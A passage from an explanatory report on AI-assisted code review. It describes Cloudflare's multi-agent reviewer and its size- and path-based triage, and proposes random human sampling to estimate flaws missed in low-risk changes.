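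Cloudflare, which runs a large internet network, uses risk differently. Its *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes up to seven specialised AI reviewers and a coordinator that approves or blocks the change. The company says the system doesn't replace human review and is biased "explicitly toward approval". The system still approves a change with one warning, withdraws its approval if several warnings suggest a pattern of risk, and blocks the merge if there is a critical finding. In a month it reviewed 48,095 merge requests (GitLab's name for pull requests), and engineers overrode it on 0.6% of them. That figure shows how seldom the system obstructed engineers, but it doesn't measure how many flaws the system approved.

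Cloudflare decides how thoroughly to review a change from its size and file paths. Changes of up to ten lines get one general reviewer and the coordinator. Changes of more than 100 lines, or to any file whose path sounds related to security, get all the specialists. If the invoice route were part of a ten-line change in a file called `invoices.py`, it would probably get the lightest review, with no security specialist. The path rule works for code that is supposed to handle security, but the invoice route is dangerous because it doesn't handle security. The invoicing company would do better to base its rule on the data involved, and require review by a person and the cross-firm test for any change that reads customers' records.

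No rule of this kind will classify every change correctly, and the errors that matter are flawed changes placed in the low-risk group, which no person reads. A team can estimate how many there are by sending a random 5% of that group to a human reviewer without telling the reviewer why. Because the sample is random, the rate of flaws found in it is a fair estimate of the rate in the other 95%, once the team allows for flaws the reviewer misses.
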